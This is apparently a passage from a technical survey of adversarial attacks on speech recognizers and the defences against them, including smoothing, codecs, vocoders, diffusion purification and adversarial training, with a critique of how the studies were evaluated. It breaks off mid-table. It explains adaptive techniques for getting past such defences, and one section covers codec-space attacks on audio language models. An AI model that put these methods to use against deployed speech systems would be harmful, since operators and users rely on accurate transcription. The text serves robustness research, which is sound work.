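Running an attack for the same number of iterations against both defences is the minimum for a fair comparison, since one defence may slow the attack more than the other. The precaution of doubling the iterations on a few recordings therefore applies to both.

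*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* follows much of this procedure. All its attacks run for 100 iterations under the same per-sample limits, on recordings with the same peak level. It also includes a random-noise control, which helps readers tell whether a defence withstands computed noise or the noise was simply too weak to matter. With a limit of 0.005 and no defence, random noise left the WER of Whisper base at 5.5%, compared with 5.3% on clean speech, while PGD raised it to 76.8%.

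Step 5 is to take the worst result on each recording because no attack is always the strongest. Nafez and colleagues used their own version of PGD, with momentum and a variable step size, for their main results. On their defended Whisper medium, it produced a WER of 24.2% in Polish, compared with 22.5% for plain PGD with 1,000 steps. In Portuguese, their version produced 21.7% and plain PGD produced 25.3%. In both cases they computed the noise on the public base model and transferred it to the defended one, so the attack that does best on the base model may not do best on the defended model.

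### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who ignores a defence computes gradients for the wrong system. Researchers have three main ways to correct this.

When a defence adds random noise, each gradient comes from one noisy copy of the recording, and another copy may give a different direction. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over several copies, which is called expectation over transformation. Suppose the true gradient for one audio sample is 1 and the noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 2. A single gradient has the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging 16 gradients divides the standard deviation by four, so the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

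The second handles a step that has no useful derivative, such as MP3 compression. The attacker runs the real step forwards but computes gradients as if it returned its input unchanged. Researchers call this a straight-through estimator. Carlini and Wagner accept that individual gradient steps are probably wrong, but found that the errors average out over many steps.

If the defence is a neural network, the attacker can differentiate through it and the recognizer together. This requires no approximation, but each step takes longer.

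The next table shows the effect of these techniques, measured by ground-truth WER in the 2021 rows and by the extra distortion Carlini and Wagner needed for the recognizer to still output the target phrase in the 2018 rows.

| Defence | Adaptation | Attack that ignores the defence | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, PGD at 35 dB (2021) | Averaged gradients | 29% | 34% |
| Vocoder, PGD with a limit of 0.01 (2021) | Differentiation through the vocoder | 32.1% | 76.7% |
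| Added noise, Carlini-Wagner (2018) | Averaged gradients | Target lost | Target survives, about 10 dB more distortion |
| MP3, Carlini-Wagner (2018) | Identity gradient | Target lost | Target survives, about 15 dB more distortion |

Both defences in the 2018 rows make the attacker raise the peak of the perturbation, by a factor of about 3 for added noise and almost 6 for MP3. They look perfect against the original attack because even slight noise removes the target sentence.

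The vocoder's performance dropped the most under the adapted targeted attack. Żelasko and colleagues tested it with a DeepSpeech 2 model trained on noisy speech. The defence still blocked the attacker's sentence, as the target WER fell only from 102.4% to 93.0%. However, the ground-truth WER rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, so the defence no longer protected the transcription of what the speaker said.

The gain against smoothing is small and less certain. At 20 dB, averaging raised the WER from 66% to 70%, but another table in the same paper gives 77% for what seems to be the same defence and attack, which would make the gain 11 points. The amount of noise the defence added also differs between the text and the table. Because averaging requires 16 gradients per step, a plain attack with 16 times as many steps would be a fairer baseline. The paper takes the result as evidence that its defence is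 robust and doesn't merely hide its gradients. That goes too far, since a different adapted attack might do better.

Olivier and Raj describe no adaptation for their later test of smoothing on Whisper, so the 35.6% WER they report for the defended base model at 35 dB may be too low.

Even an adapted attack can be too weak to test a defence, as the 2026 codec study shows. A neural audio codec such as EnCodec compresses speech by replacing each vector in an encoding with the nearest entry from a learned list, called a codebook, and then encoding the remaining error with further codebooks. PGD that ignored the codec, with a limit of 0.001, produced a WER of 10.5% on Whisper base behind EnCodec. An attack that combined averaging with the identity gradient produced only 7.1%, although its limit was five times as high. An attacker who knows more and may add more noise should never do worse, so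 the second attack must have missed more damaging noise within its limit. The study confirms this by tracking the loss, which hardly moved.

The researchers then replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries, which does have a useful gradient. An entry at a squared distance d from the vector gets a weight proportional to

exp(−d / τ)

where τ is a temperature that falls from about 1 to 0.1 during the attack. With two entries at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are 57% and 43% at the start and 95% and 5% at the end, so the average gradually turns into a choice. The final test always uses the real codec.

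This attack made far more progress than PGD that ignored the codec. A medium number of codebooks had looked best against the earlier attack, but that advantage largely disappeared under the new one. The researchers used one temperature schedule throughout and say their results are not worst cases, so a better-tuned attack could do even more damage.

When the defence consists of retrained weights, ordinary PGD on those weights already takes it into account. The score then depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. Nafez and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method with Whisper medium on Polish speech at 27 dB. The WER was 24.2% with noise computed on the public base model, 44.1% with noise from a substitute that the attacker had trained in the same way on other data, and 57.5% with noise computed on the real weights. Standard adversarial training gave 44.0% with noise from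 the base model and 57.0% with noise from the real weights, so their method is much better only when the attacker lacks the real weights and relies on the base model.

A defence that works against one kind of attack can also fail against another. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), adversarial training and input processing greatly weakened several attacks on Whisper small that add noise to the waveform, but were much less effective against an attack that alters acoustic features and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound. The rebuilt audio can differ from the original in every sample without sounding noisy, so a test limited to high SNRs might leave out such an attack.

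### Caps, thresholds and target sentences

Some papers, including the 2021 smoothing paper, cap the WER at 100%, and others don't. Suppose an attack produces WERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 440% on four recordings, the last because the recognizer kept repeating a phrase. The mean is 125% without a cap and 40% with one. Żelasko and colleagues, who use no cap, report a WER of 485.7% in one test.

Capping WER hides runaway transcripts, but without a cap a few of them can dominate the result. This is probably why some intervals in the codec study are so wide. Under the attack with averaging and the identity gradient, Whisper had a WER of 104.7% ± 17.2 points behind MP3 and 32.6% ± 2.1 points behind Opus, another conventional codec, on the same number of recordings.

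The average WER also depends on how it is calculated. If a recognizer gets both words of a two-word recording wrong and all 18 words of another right, the mean of the two WERs is 50%, but dividing total errors by total words gives 10%.

*Hearing the Unspoken* counts an untargeted attack as successful if it raises a recording's WER by at least a chosen threshold. If WER rises by 5, 12, 30, 55 and 80 points on five recordings, the success rate is 80% with a threshold of 10 points and 40% with a threshold of 50. The study also scores the attacked stretch of speech separately. If an attack ruins three seconds of a 15-second recording, the WER there may be 100% while the WER for the whole recording is only about 20%. Settings that need more audio leave out the shorter recordings, so the number tested falls from 1,850 to 859.

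Longer targets need more noise, so the choice of target sentence matters in targeted attacks. The smoothing paper has three fixed targets of different lengths and uses the one closest in length to the speech. Żelasko and colleagues also match lengths, while the Whisper study uses the same target for every recording. Target WER is also coarser for short targets. One wrong word in the smoothing paper's four-word target "Really short test string" gives a WER of 25%, compared with 5% in a 20-word sentence.

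### Samples of 17 and 100 recordings

Because the attacks are slow, many results come from few recordings. The targeted attack on Whisper succeeded on 14 of 17 recordings (82%) for the English-only small model and on 9 of 17 (53%) for the multilingual one. A 95% interval shows how far such a rate might differ from the rate over a very large number of similar recordings.

The simplest formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. For 14 of 17 its upper end is just over 100%. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples:

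[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of recordings and z = 1.96. For the two models this gives

14 of 17: (0.824 + 0.113 ± 0.214) / 1.226, or about 59% to 94%

9 of 17: (0.529 + 0.113 ± 0.263) / 1.226, or about 31% to 74%

The intervals overlap widely, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, especially if both models faced the same 17 recordings and can be compared on each one. In the clearest possible case, the attack would have succeeded on five recordings against only the English-only model and on none against only the multilingual model. If the models were equally vulnerable, the probability that all five successes would be against the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. That is suggestive evidence of a difference at best, and it would be weaker if the attack had succeeded on any recording against only the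 multilingual model.

A perfect score is uncertain too. Success on 17 of 17 recordings gives an interval of 82% to 100%, and success on 100 of 100 gives 96% to 100%. With 100 recordings, a success rate of 66%, like the one for the LSTM encoder-decoder in the seven-model comparison, has an interval of 56% to 75%.

Intervals for WER need another method, because errors cluster within recordings. One wrong word can cause more errors in the rest of a transcript, so 100 recordings of 20 words are not 2,000 independent trials. The codec study uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws as many recordings as the original sample contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the WER each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For undefended Whisper base under PGD with a limit of 0.001, the WER on 1,000 recordings was 38.5%, plus or minus 5.2 points. The interval's width is roughly inversely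 proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with 100 recordings it would be about plus or minus 16 points.

The same attack on wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model, had an interval of only ±0.7 points, which would grow to about ±2.3 with 100 recordings. DeepSpeech 2 is also a CTC model, so the 5-point gain from adapting PGD to smoothing may not be due to chance, but the paper gives no interval to check this.

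## Defences that change the audio before recognition

An attacker computes a perturbation for one exact waveform, so a defender can try to disrupt it by changing the waveform before recognition. These defences add random noise, compress the recording or rebuild it from a coarser description of the sound. They need no examples of attacks and suit people who use a recognizer they did not train. But any change that removes the perturbation also removes some of the speech. Nafez and colleagues note that such defences often fail against perturbations computed on a public base model and may worsen transcripts of unattacked recordings.

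### Drowning the perturbation in random noise

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each sample of every recording. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and in 2021 *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* adapted it to speech.

On the 10-second example recording, noise with σ = 0.02 has an L2 norm of about 0.02 × √160,000 = 8, which is an SNR of 9.5 dB. A perturbation at 30 dB has a norm of 0.759, less than a tenth of that. A recognizer that can transcribe the clean recording through this noise therefore has a good chance of transcribing the attacked one too. The defender still has to train the recognizer to cope with random noise, but developers know how to do that.

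Without any preparation, the noise does serious damage. DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 9.7% on clean audiobooks, 27% with σ = 0.01 and 63% with σ = 0.02. The 2021 smoothing paper tries two remedies:

- **Fine-tuning.** One more epoch of training, on speech with added noise of the same strength, brought the WER down to 11% and 16%.
- **Filtering.** A classical enhancement method estimates how strong the speech is relative to the noise at each frequency and turns down the frequencies where noise dominates. This left the model unchanged and gave WERs of 17% and 33%.

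Using both gave 12% and 18%, no better than fine-tuning alone. A neural enhancement network did worse than the classical filter, most likely because it had learned to remove everyday noise rather than Gaussian noise.

### Why the vote goes word by word

Smoothing an image classifier means classifying many noisy copies of the picture and taking the most common answer. This fails for sentences because too many answers are possible. In the 2021 experiments, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so none was more common than the others.

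Suppose each word of a 20-word sentence is transcribed correctly in 80% of the noisy copies, independently of the other words. Then only about 1% of the copies (0.8²⁰) are entirely correct, and a set of 16 copies will probably contain none. But at any single position, the correct word gets an outright majority of the 16 votes more than 99% of the time.

The smoothing defence uses ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction) to combine one recognizer's transcripts of several noisy copies of the audio. The US standards institute NIST introduced ROVER in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognizers. The program starts with the first transcript and aligns the others with it one at a time, using the timing of the words and keeping substitutions, insertions and deletions to a minimum. It then picks the most frequent word at each position. "No word" is also a candidate, so the vote can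 remove an inserted word.

| | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Copy 1 | please call her after lunch |
| Copy 2 | police call me after lunch |
| Copy 3 | please call me after launch |
| Vote | please call me after lunch |

All three copies contain an error, but the vote does not.

The measured gain is smaller than the calculation suggests. With σ = 0.02 and no other remedy, ROVER with 16 copies lowered the WER from 63% to 50%, and 32 copies did no better. The copies are not independent, since a mumbled word is likely to be misrecognized in most of them, and voting cannot correct an error that most copies share. A vote on whole sentences over 100 copies gave 69%, worse than a single copy. Averaging the model's character scores over 100 copies gave 62%. Averaging is also vulnerable to attack, because a few copies with extreme scores can outweigh the rest, whereas each copy counts once in a vote.

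Fine-tuning and ROVER together reduced the WER with σ = 0.02 to 12%. With σ = 0.01 it was 9%, about the same as for the original model without noise. This requires 16 runs of the recognizer per recording, although a graphics processor can handle them as one batch.

### DeepSpeech 2 under attack

The next table gives results for the first 100 recordings of the LibriSpeech test set. The full defence combines added noise, fine-tuning and ROVER, and the attacks on it average 16 gradients at each step. The last column is the SNR at which the Carlini-Wagner attack reached its target, so a lower figure means a better defence.

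| Defence | WER, no attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 30 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | Carlini-Wagner: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuning only, σ = 0.02 | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Full defence, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
| Full defence, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |

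The full defence roughly halves the error rate at 35 and 30 dB. Doubling σ is not worthwhile against PGD, since it adds 5 points to the error rate on clean speech and helps only at 20 dB. It clearly helps against the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the attacker needs a perturbation with twice the amplitude. On a recording like the 10-second example, the defence's noise has an SNR of 15.6 dB with σ = 0.01 and 9.5 dB with σ = 0.02. These figures are close to the 14 and 8 dB that the attacker needed, so making the recognizer output the attacker's sentence despite the defence took a perturbation about as loud as the random noise.

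Much of the protection comes from fine-tuning. A model trained on noisy speech but run without added noise lowers the attacker's SNR from 27 to 15 dB. ROVER voting helps little under attack but more on clean speech. With σ = 0.02, removing it raises the WER from 34% to 35% under attack at 35 dB, and from 14% to 19% on clean speech.

The abstract claims robustness to all attacks that use inaudible noise. This is fair for targeted attacks, which needed loud noise to succeed, but too strong for PGD. Under PGD at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, even the best version of the defence got nearly a third of the words wrong.

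The tables give the noise strength σ as 0.01 and 0.02, but the description of the experiments gives 0.1 and 0.2. The tables are almost certainly right. On the example recording, σ = 0.1 would make the noise louder than the speech, and Żelasko and colleagues found that this much noise completely broke both of their recognizers. The description also gives the SNR of the defence's noise as 10 to 14 dB for the lower setting and 7 to 11 dB for the higher one. These ranges fit the smaller values of σ far better, but they can't both be exact, because they differ by 3 dB and doubling σ lowers the SNR by 6 dB.

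Żelasko and colleagues also tested noise with σ = 0.01, without voting, against the psychoacoustic attack. The noise ruined the attacker's sentence on DeepSpeech 2, but on the Espresso Transformer it raised the target WER only from 4.0% to 24.7%, so most of the sentence remained in the transcript. The attack on Espresso started from a limit of 0.75 on each sample, 75 times the limit used on DeepSpeech 2, and its perturbation may have been stronger than the defence's noise. The study gives no SNR that could show whether it was.

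### What the certificate covers

No experiment can rule out a better attack, which is why the guarantee that comes with smoothing is attractive. As described earlier, it starts from the share p of noisy copies whose transcripts are acceptable, meaning close enough to some fixed sentence. More than half stay acceptable under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The formula follows from what a perturbation does to the noisy copies. Together they form a cloud around the recording, and adding δ shifts the whole cloud by a distance of ‖δ‖₂. The worst case is that all the unacceptable copies lie on the side towards which δ pushes, behind a flat boundary. The acceptable share then falls from p to

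Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than R.

With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so

R = 0.02 × 1.28 = 0.0256

For the example recording, with ‖x‖₂ = 24 and R = 0.0256, the guarantee covers only perturbations with an SNR above 20 · log₁₀(24 / 0.0256), or about 59 dB. A perturbation at 35 dB has a norm of 0.427, almost 17 times R, and one at 25 dB has a norm of 1.35, about 53 times R, so the guarantee does not cover any attack in the table. The resistance at 25 to 35 dB is an experimental result, and a stronger attack could still succeed.

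Adding more noise would not extend the defence's coverage to an SNR of 35 dB. With p = 0.9, that would require σ = 0.33, which gives the noise more than five times the amplitude of the speech, and no recognizer could keep 90% of its transcripts acceptable at that noise level.

The number of samples is the reason for the gap. The random noise has a norm of about σ · √N, while R is only σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the guaranteed SNR is higher than the SNR of the defence's own noise by

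20 · log₁₀(√N / Φ⁻¹(p))

For 160,000 samples and p = 0.9, this is about 50 dB. Every doubling of the recording's length adds another 3 dB.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the fixed sentence is correct, so a recognizer that consistently mistranscribes a recording can have a certificate for the wrong transcript. Estimating the share p requires tens of thousands of noisy copies of each recording, so the 2021 smoothing paper proves the guarantee but certifies no transcripts.

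Such a calculation is feasible for smaller models. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a network that recognises single spoken keywords, using 10,000 noisy copies of each one-second clip. With σ = 0.02, the network classified 92% of the clips correctly with some guarantee of robustness. The median certified radius was 0.064, which they convert to an SNR of 66 dB.

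That radius is 3.2σ, the largest that 10,000 copies can guarantee. Even if the network gives the same output for every copy, the statistical test can only establish that p is at least 0.9993, and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is 3.2. So for at least half of the clips, the guarantee was limited by the number of copies rather than by the network's behaviour. A million copies with the same output would raise the factor to about 4.35 and improve the guaranteed SNR by less than 3 dB.

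The same σ can also give very different noise levels relative to the speech. The reported radius and SNR imply that Park and colleagues scaled their clips to an RMS level of 1, where σ = 0.02 gives quiet noise, with an SNR of 34 dB. On the example recording, the same σ gives an SNR of 9.5 dB. For this reason, they recommend stating certificates as an SNR and reporting the scaling and any processing done after the noise is added. For instance, limiting the noisy audio to the range from −1 to 1 reduced the certified share from 92% to 80% at their lowest noise level. At an RMS level of 1, much of the speech lies outside that range, so this clipping distorts it.

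### Smoothing on Whisper

Whisper is robust to random noise even without special training, which makes it a natural candidate for smoothing. Olivier and Raj's 2022 study briefly tested smoothing on the base model.

| Whisper base | WER, no attack | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

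With σ = 0.02, the noise prevents more than half of the errors at 35 dB but nearly triples the error rate on clean speech. Raising σ to 0.03 makes every figure worse. Under the earlier weighting of clean and attacked speech, the defended model has the lower average WER only if more than about 10% of recordings contain such an attack.

The paper describes no attack adapted to the added noise, so the defended model's error rates under attack may be too low. Olivier and Raj say that smoothing "is not a silver bullet", because its guarantee applies only to perturbations with a small L2 norm.

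### MP3 and neural codecs

MP3 compression discards sounds that listeners would not hear, so it might also remove a perturbation meant to be inaudible. In the DeepSpeech 2 table, it worsens results on clean speech by only one point but helps very little against PGD at 35 dB. It forces the Carlini-Wagner attacker to use a louder perturbation, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 to 16 dB. The attack still gets 97% of the target's words right, so the attacker must have accounted for the compression, as Carlini and Wagner had done in 2018.

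Stronger compression can harm recognition more than the attack does. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* compares MP3 at 8 kilobits per second, a very low rate, with other codecs. The next table gives WERs under a PGD attack that changes each sample by at most 0.001 and was computed without accounting for the codec. All recordings had a peak of 1, so a recording with the example's crest factor of 20 dB would have an SNR of at least 40 dB.

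| Codec | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus halved the error rate of Whisper but raised that of wav2vec 2.0, which the attack had hardly damaged. The three neural codecs helped both recognizers. Using more codebooks in these codecs preserves more detail in the speech but also lets more of the perturbation through. A medium number looked best until the attack used a smooth version of the codec.

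An attacker can also search for the perturbation inside the codec. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) changes the codec's internal encoding of a recording instead of its samples. A codec discards many small changes to a waveform but preserves what its encoding can express, so changes made to the encoding survive compression. The paper attacked language models that accept speech and, from a comparison at equal SNR, attributes the advantage to searching in the encoding. It concludes that lossy compression is better understood as an attack surface than as a defence. The paper did not attack speech recognizers, so the conclusion may not hold for them, but it is consistent with the weak results for MP3.

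### Rebuilding the waveform with a vocoder

A vocoder defence keeps only the log-mel spectrogram of a recording and has a neural network create a new waveform from it. The spectrogram leaves out the exact phase of each frequency and merges neighbouring frequencies into bands, and the network has learned to produce only speech. Both should make it hard for a perturbation to survive.

This argument is limited because Whisper itself computes a log-mel spectrogram, so a perturbation can affect Whisper only by changing that spectrogram. A perfect vocoder would reproduce the changed spectrogram and so preserve the attack. The protection must therefore come from differences between the vocoder's spectrogram and the recognizer's, and from reconstruction errors.

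Żelasko and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN, which they trained on 100,000 audiobook recordings. The training uses a second network, trained to distinguish the vocoder's output from real speech, and a comparison of the spectra of the two. The table gives WERs on 100 recordings. "Noise training" means that the recognizer was also trained on speech with added Gaussian noise. For the example recording, the two PGD limits guarantee SNRs of at least 35.6 and 15.6 dB.

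| Recognizer and defence | No attack | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.01 | Psychoacoustic: ground-truth WER | Psychoacoustic: target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 46.4% | 97.5% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| + vocoder | 14.1% | 16.0% | 38.4% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| + vocoder, noise training | 17.0% | 31.4% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attacked through the vocoder | 17.5% | 44.2% | 76.7% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
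| Espresso Transformer | 4.4% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| + vocoder | 5.3% | 6.1% | 19.6% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| + vocoder, noise training | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

On Espresso, as on DeepSpeech 2, the vocoder blocked the attacker's sentence but recovered the speaker's own words only in part.

When the attacker differentiated through the vocoder, the defence still prevented the target sentence from being transcribed but gave no other protection, as described earlier. Quiet PGD noise, with a limit of 0.001, produced a WER of 44.2%, almost as high as on DeepSpeech 2 with no defence. These PGD attacks took only seven steps, so a longer search might raise the WER further.

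The best result in the table, 15.8% on Espresso, was measured against an attack that did not take the vocoder into account. Żelasko and colleagues ran the attack through the vocoder only on DeepSpeech 2, because Espresso is larger and would have needed too much computing time. It is unknown whether Espresso would still reach 15.8% if the attack included the vocoder, and the DeepSpeech 2 results give little reason to expect that it would.

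For DeepSpeech 2 with the vocoder and noise training, PGD with a limit of only 0.0001 raised the WER from 17.0% to 30.4%, and raising the limit a hundredfold added less than two points more. A perturbation that quiet, computed without the vocoder, should not have such a large effect. Perhaps the clean and attacked recordings were processed differently, in which case the attack did not cause all of the increase.

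The vocoder increases errors on clean speech partly because the recognizer was not trained on its slightly unnatural output. Training DeepSpeech 2 on rebuilt and noisy speech lowered its clean WER with the vocoder in place from 17.0% to 11.3%, close to the undefended 10.9%. The ground-truth WER under the psychoacoustic attack was 42.3%.

### Adding the noise to the spectrogram

In 2022 Mehlman and colleagues combined noise and resynthesis in a defence called mel domain noise flooding. It adds Gaussian noise to the mel spectrogram, then uses a vocoder to rebuild the waveform. They had found that PGD perturbations are strongest at low frequencies, so they made the added noise stronger there too. They fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on a mixture of 70% rebuilt and 30% original speech, with noise added to both.

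The table compares ground-truth WERs on 500 recordings under targeted PGD at fixed SNRs. The vocoder is MelGAN. The smoothing defence adds noise to the waveform at 15 dB and averages the character probabilities over five noisy copies.

| Defence | No attack | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 91.4% | 102.5% |
| Smoothing | 15.7% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| Vocoder only | 14.8% | 50.5% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
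| Vocoder and spectrogram noise | 16.0% | 19.9% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

With this vocoder, rebuilding the speech gives little protection by itself, and most of the protection comes from the noise. Smoothing works slightly better at 40 and 30 dB, while adding noise to the spectrogram works much better at 20 dB. Listeners can hear a perturbation at 20 dB fairly easily, so for hidden attacks the results at 30 and 40 dB matter more, and smoothing is both the simpler and the better defence at those levels.

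Mehlman and colleagues tested their defence with an attack that averages gradients over five runs. Under an L2 limit of 1.5, which keeps the example recording's signal-to-noise ratio at about 24 dB or higher, averaging raised the word error rate (WER) from 52.4% to 63.3%. With smoothing, the WER was 70.6% under the ordinary attack.

A second version, built on WaveGAN, looked stronger, but they did not repeat this check for it. PGD with a limit of 0.01 and up to 100 steps gave it a WER of only 41.0%. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, seven steps under the same limit produced a WER of 76.7% when the gradients passed through a vocoder of the same type. The recognizers were trained differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the longer attack did not use the vocoder's gradients properly. WaveGAN also takes random noise as an input, and Mehlman and colleagues note that this makes the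 gradients vary from step to step.

Another result suggests that the search got stuck in some of these attacks. When the researchers spread the spectrogram noise evenly over all frequencies instead of shaping it, the WER under the limit of 0.01 fell from 65.6% to 25.8%, while the WER under the L2 limit of 1.5 rose from 52.4% to 64.0%. On the undefended model, attacks under the limit of 0.01 had caused far more errors than those under the L2 limit, so their weaker effect here is hard to explain unless the search failed.

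Their Carlini-Wagner results are not usable as printed. The ground-truth WERs in the four rows are 106.3%, 43.8%, 93.8% and 56.3%, which are 17/16, 7/16, 15/16 and 9/16 after rounding. The target WERs are 66.7%, 100%, 88.9% and 105.6%, or 12/18, 18/18, 16/18 and 19/18. A single 16-word recording with an 18-word target would produce this pattern, but averages over the stated 246 recordings would be extremely unlikely to. The target WER is also 66.7% without any defence, so the attack mostly failed even on the undefended recognizer.

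### Diffusion purification

Denoising networks trained on ordinary noise generalise poorly to adversarial perturbations, so they offer little defence. *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) tested several such networks against targeted attacks on DeepSpeech at an SNR of about 10 dB. The best one lowered the share of successful attacks only from 90% to 83%. Measured against the clean waveform, its output had a higher SNR than the attacked recording but a lower PESQ score.

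Diffusion purification masks the adversarial perturbation with Gaussian noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The model trains on recordings with gradually increasing noise and learns to undo each step. To purify an incoming recording, the defender applies a few of these noising steps and then has the model reverse them.

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues applied this defence to whole sentences in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), after earlier work on single keywords. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 900 Common Voice recordings and passed the audio through the diffusion model DiffWave before DeepSpeech transcribed it. Step t of DiffWave adds noise with a variance of 0.0001 × t, and the total variance is almost exactly the sum over the steps. Two steps give a variance of 0.0003, which is a standard deviation of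 0.017, nearly the same as smoothing with σ = 0.02.

The table gives their results for recordings of three to four seconds, with the noise level calculated from the schedule. The character error rate is like the WER but counts letters instead of words.

| Steps | Noise added (σ) | Character error rate, no attack | Character error rate, attacked | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.0% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
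| 1 | 0.010 | 24.3% | 65.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 32.7% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 49.0% | 54.0% | 0% |

After two steps, no recording produced the target sentence any more, which is why Kühne and colleagues call this a complete defence. Measured against the ground truth, it is far from complete, because 60% of the characters were still wrong and the error rate on clean speech had more than doubled. After five steps, the transcripts of attacked and clean recordings are almost equally bad.

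The zero in the last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack did not account for the diffusion model. In 2018, slight random noise was already enough to remove a target sentence from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner example. The study gives no SNR, so it can't show whether the defence forces an attacker to use a louder perturbation.

The same model works better as a detector. Kühne and colleagues transcribed each recording before and after two steps of purification and flagged it if more than 57% of the characters changed. This flagged at least 94% of the attacked recordings but also 19% to 24% of the clean ones, which is too many for a service that receives few attacks.

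A serious test has to attack through the purification, which takes a lot of computation. Kühne and colleagues needed 0.88 seconds for one step of purification on a three-to-four-second recording, using a consumer graphics processor. A Carlini-Wagner attack with 5,000 iterations that averages eight noisy runs per iteration would need 40,000 purifications. Run one after another, they would take almost ten hours per recording, not counting gradient computation.

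Research on fake-speech detectors has begun to test these defences, with smaller attacks. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses PGD with 20 steps and eight noisy runs per step, on 240 recordings. It leaves out one competing defence because each evaluation takes three diffusion passes. The score combines errors on clean and attacked audio, so lower is better. On one of the two detectors, the paper's own method scored best at 14.2%, compared with 15.8% for the best simple audio transformation and 18.3% for DiffPure, the standard diffusion defence. A 20-step attack is weak by the standards of speech recognition, but DiffPure still did worse than a transformation that needs much less computation.

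## Adversarial training and fine-tuning

Developers can also train a recognizer to resist perturbations. In adversarial training, they attack the recognizer while they train it and give it the correct transcript of each attacked recording. Only the weights change, so the finished recognizer runs as fast as before. But the training is slow, and the protection depends on which attacks the developers used.

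### One training step

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal for image classifiers as a minimum over a maximum. For a recognizer f with weights θ it is

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum in brackets is the untargeted attack on a training recording x with transcript y, and the minimum is ordinary training on the attacked recordings. One training step goes as follows.

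1. Take a recording and its correct transcript.
2. Run PGD against the recognizer's current weights to find δ.
3. Keep δ fixed and compute the loss for the correct transcript of x + δ. Many recipes add the loss on the clean recording, to preserve accuracy on ordinary speech.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Suppose the speaker says "the meeting starts at nine" and PGD makes "night" more probable than "nine". The training update raises the probability of "nine" for the attacked audio. This changes the weights, so PGD must be run again next time and may find another word that is easy to change.

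Step 2 takes most of the time, because every PGD step requires running the whole network forwards and backwards. Nafez and colleagues measured this on Whisper medium with 30 hours of Polish speech and one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. A pass through the data took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.91 hours with ten-step attacks. At that rate, 500-step attacks would take about 125 hours per pass, or about three weeks for the four passes in their recipe.

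### Weak attacks in training, strong attacks in the test

Adversarial training from scratch also has trouble converging on speech. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) therefore took a recognizer already trained on clean audiobooks and fine-tuned it on seven-step PGD attacks, with per-sample limits drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.02. In two other versions, they put a denoiser, a small network that cleans the waveform, in front of the recognizer and trained either both networks or only the denoiser.

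They tested all versions on 100 recordings with targeted PGD, using gradients through the whole system. The defended versions also add very faint random noise to the input.

| Trained on attacks | WER, no attack | 7 steps, limit 0.01 | 500 steps, limit 0.01 | Target WER | 500 steps, limit 0.1 | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
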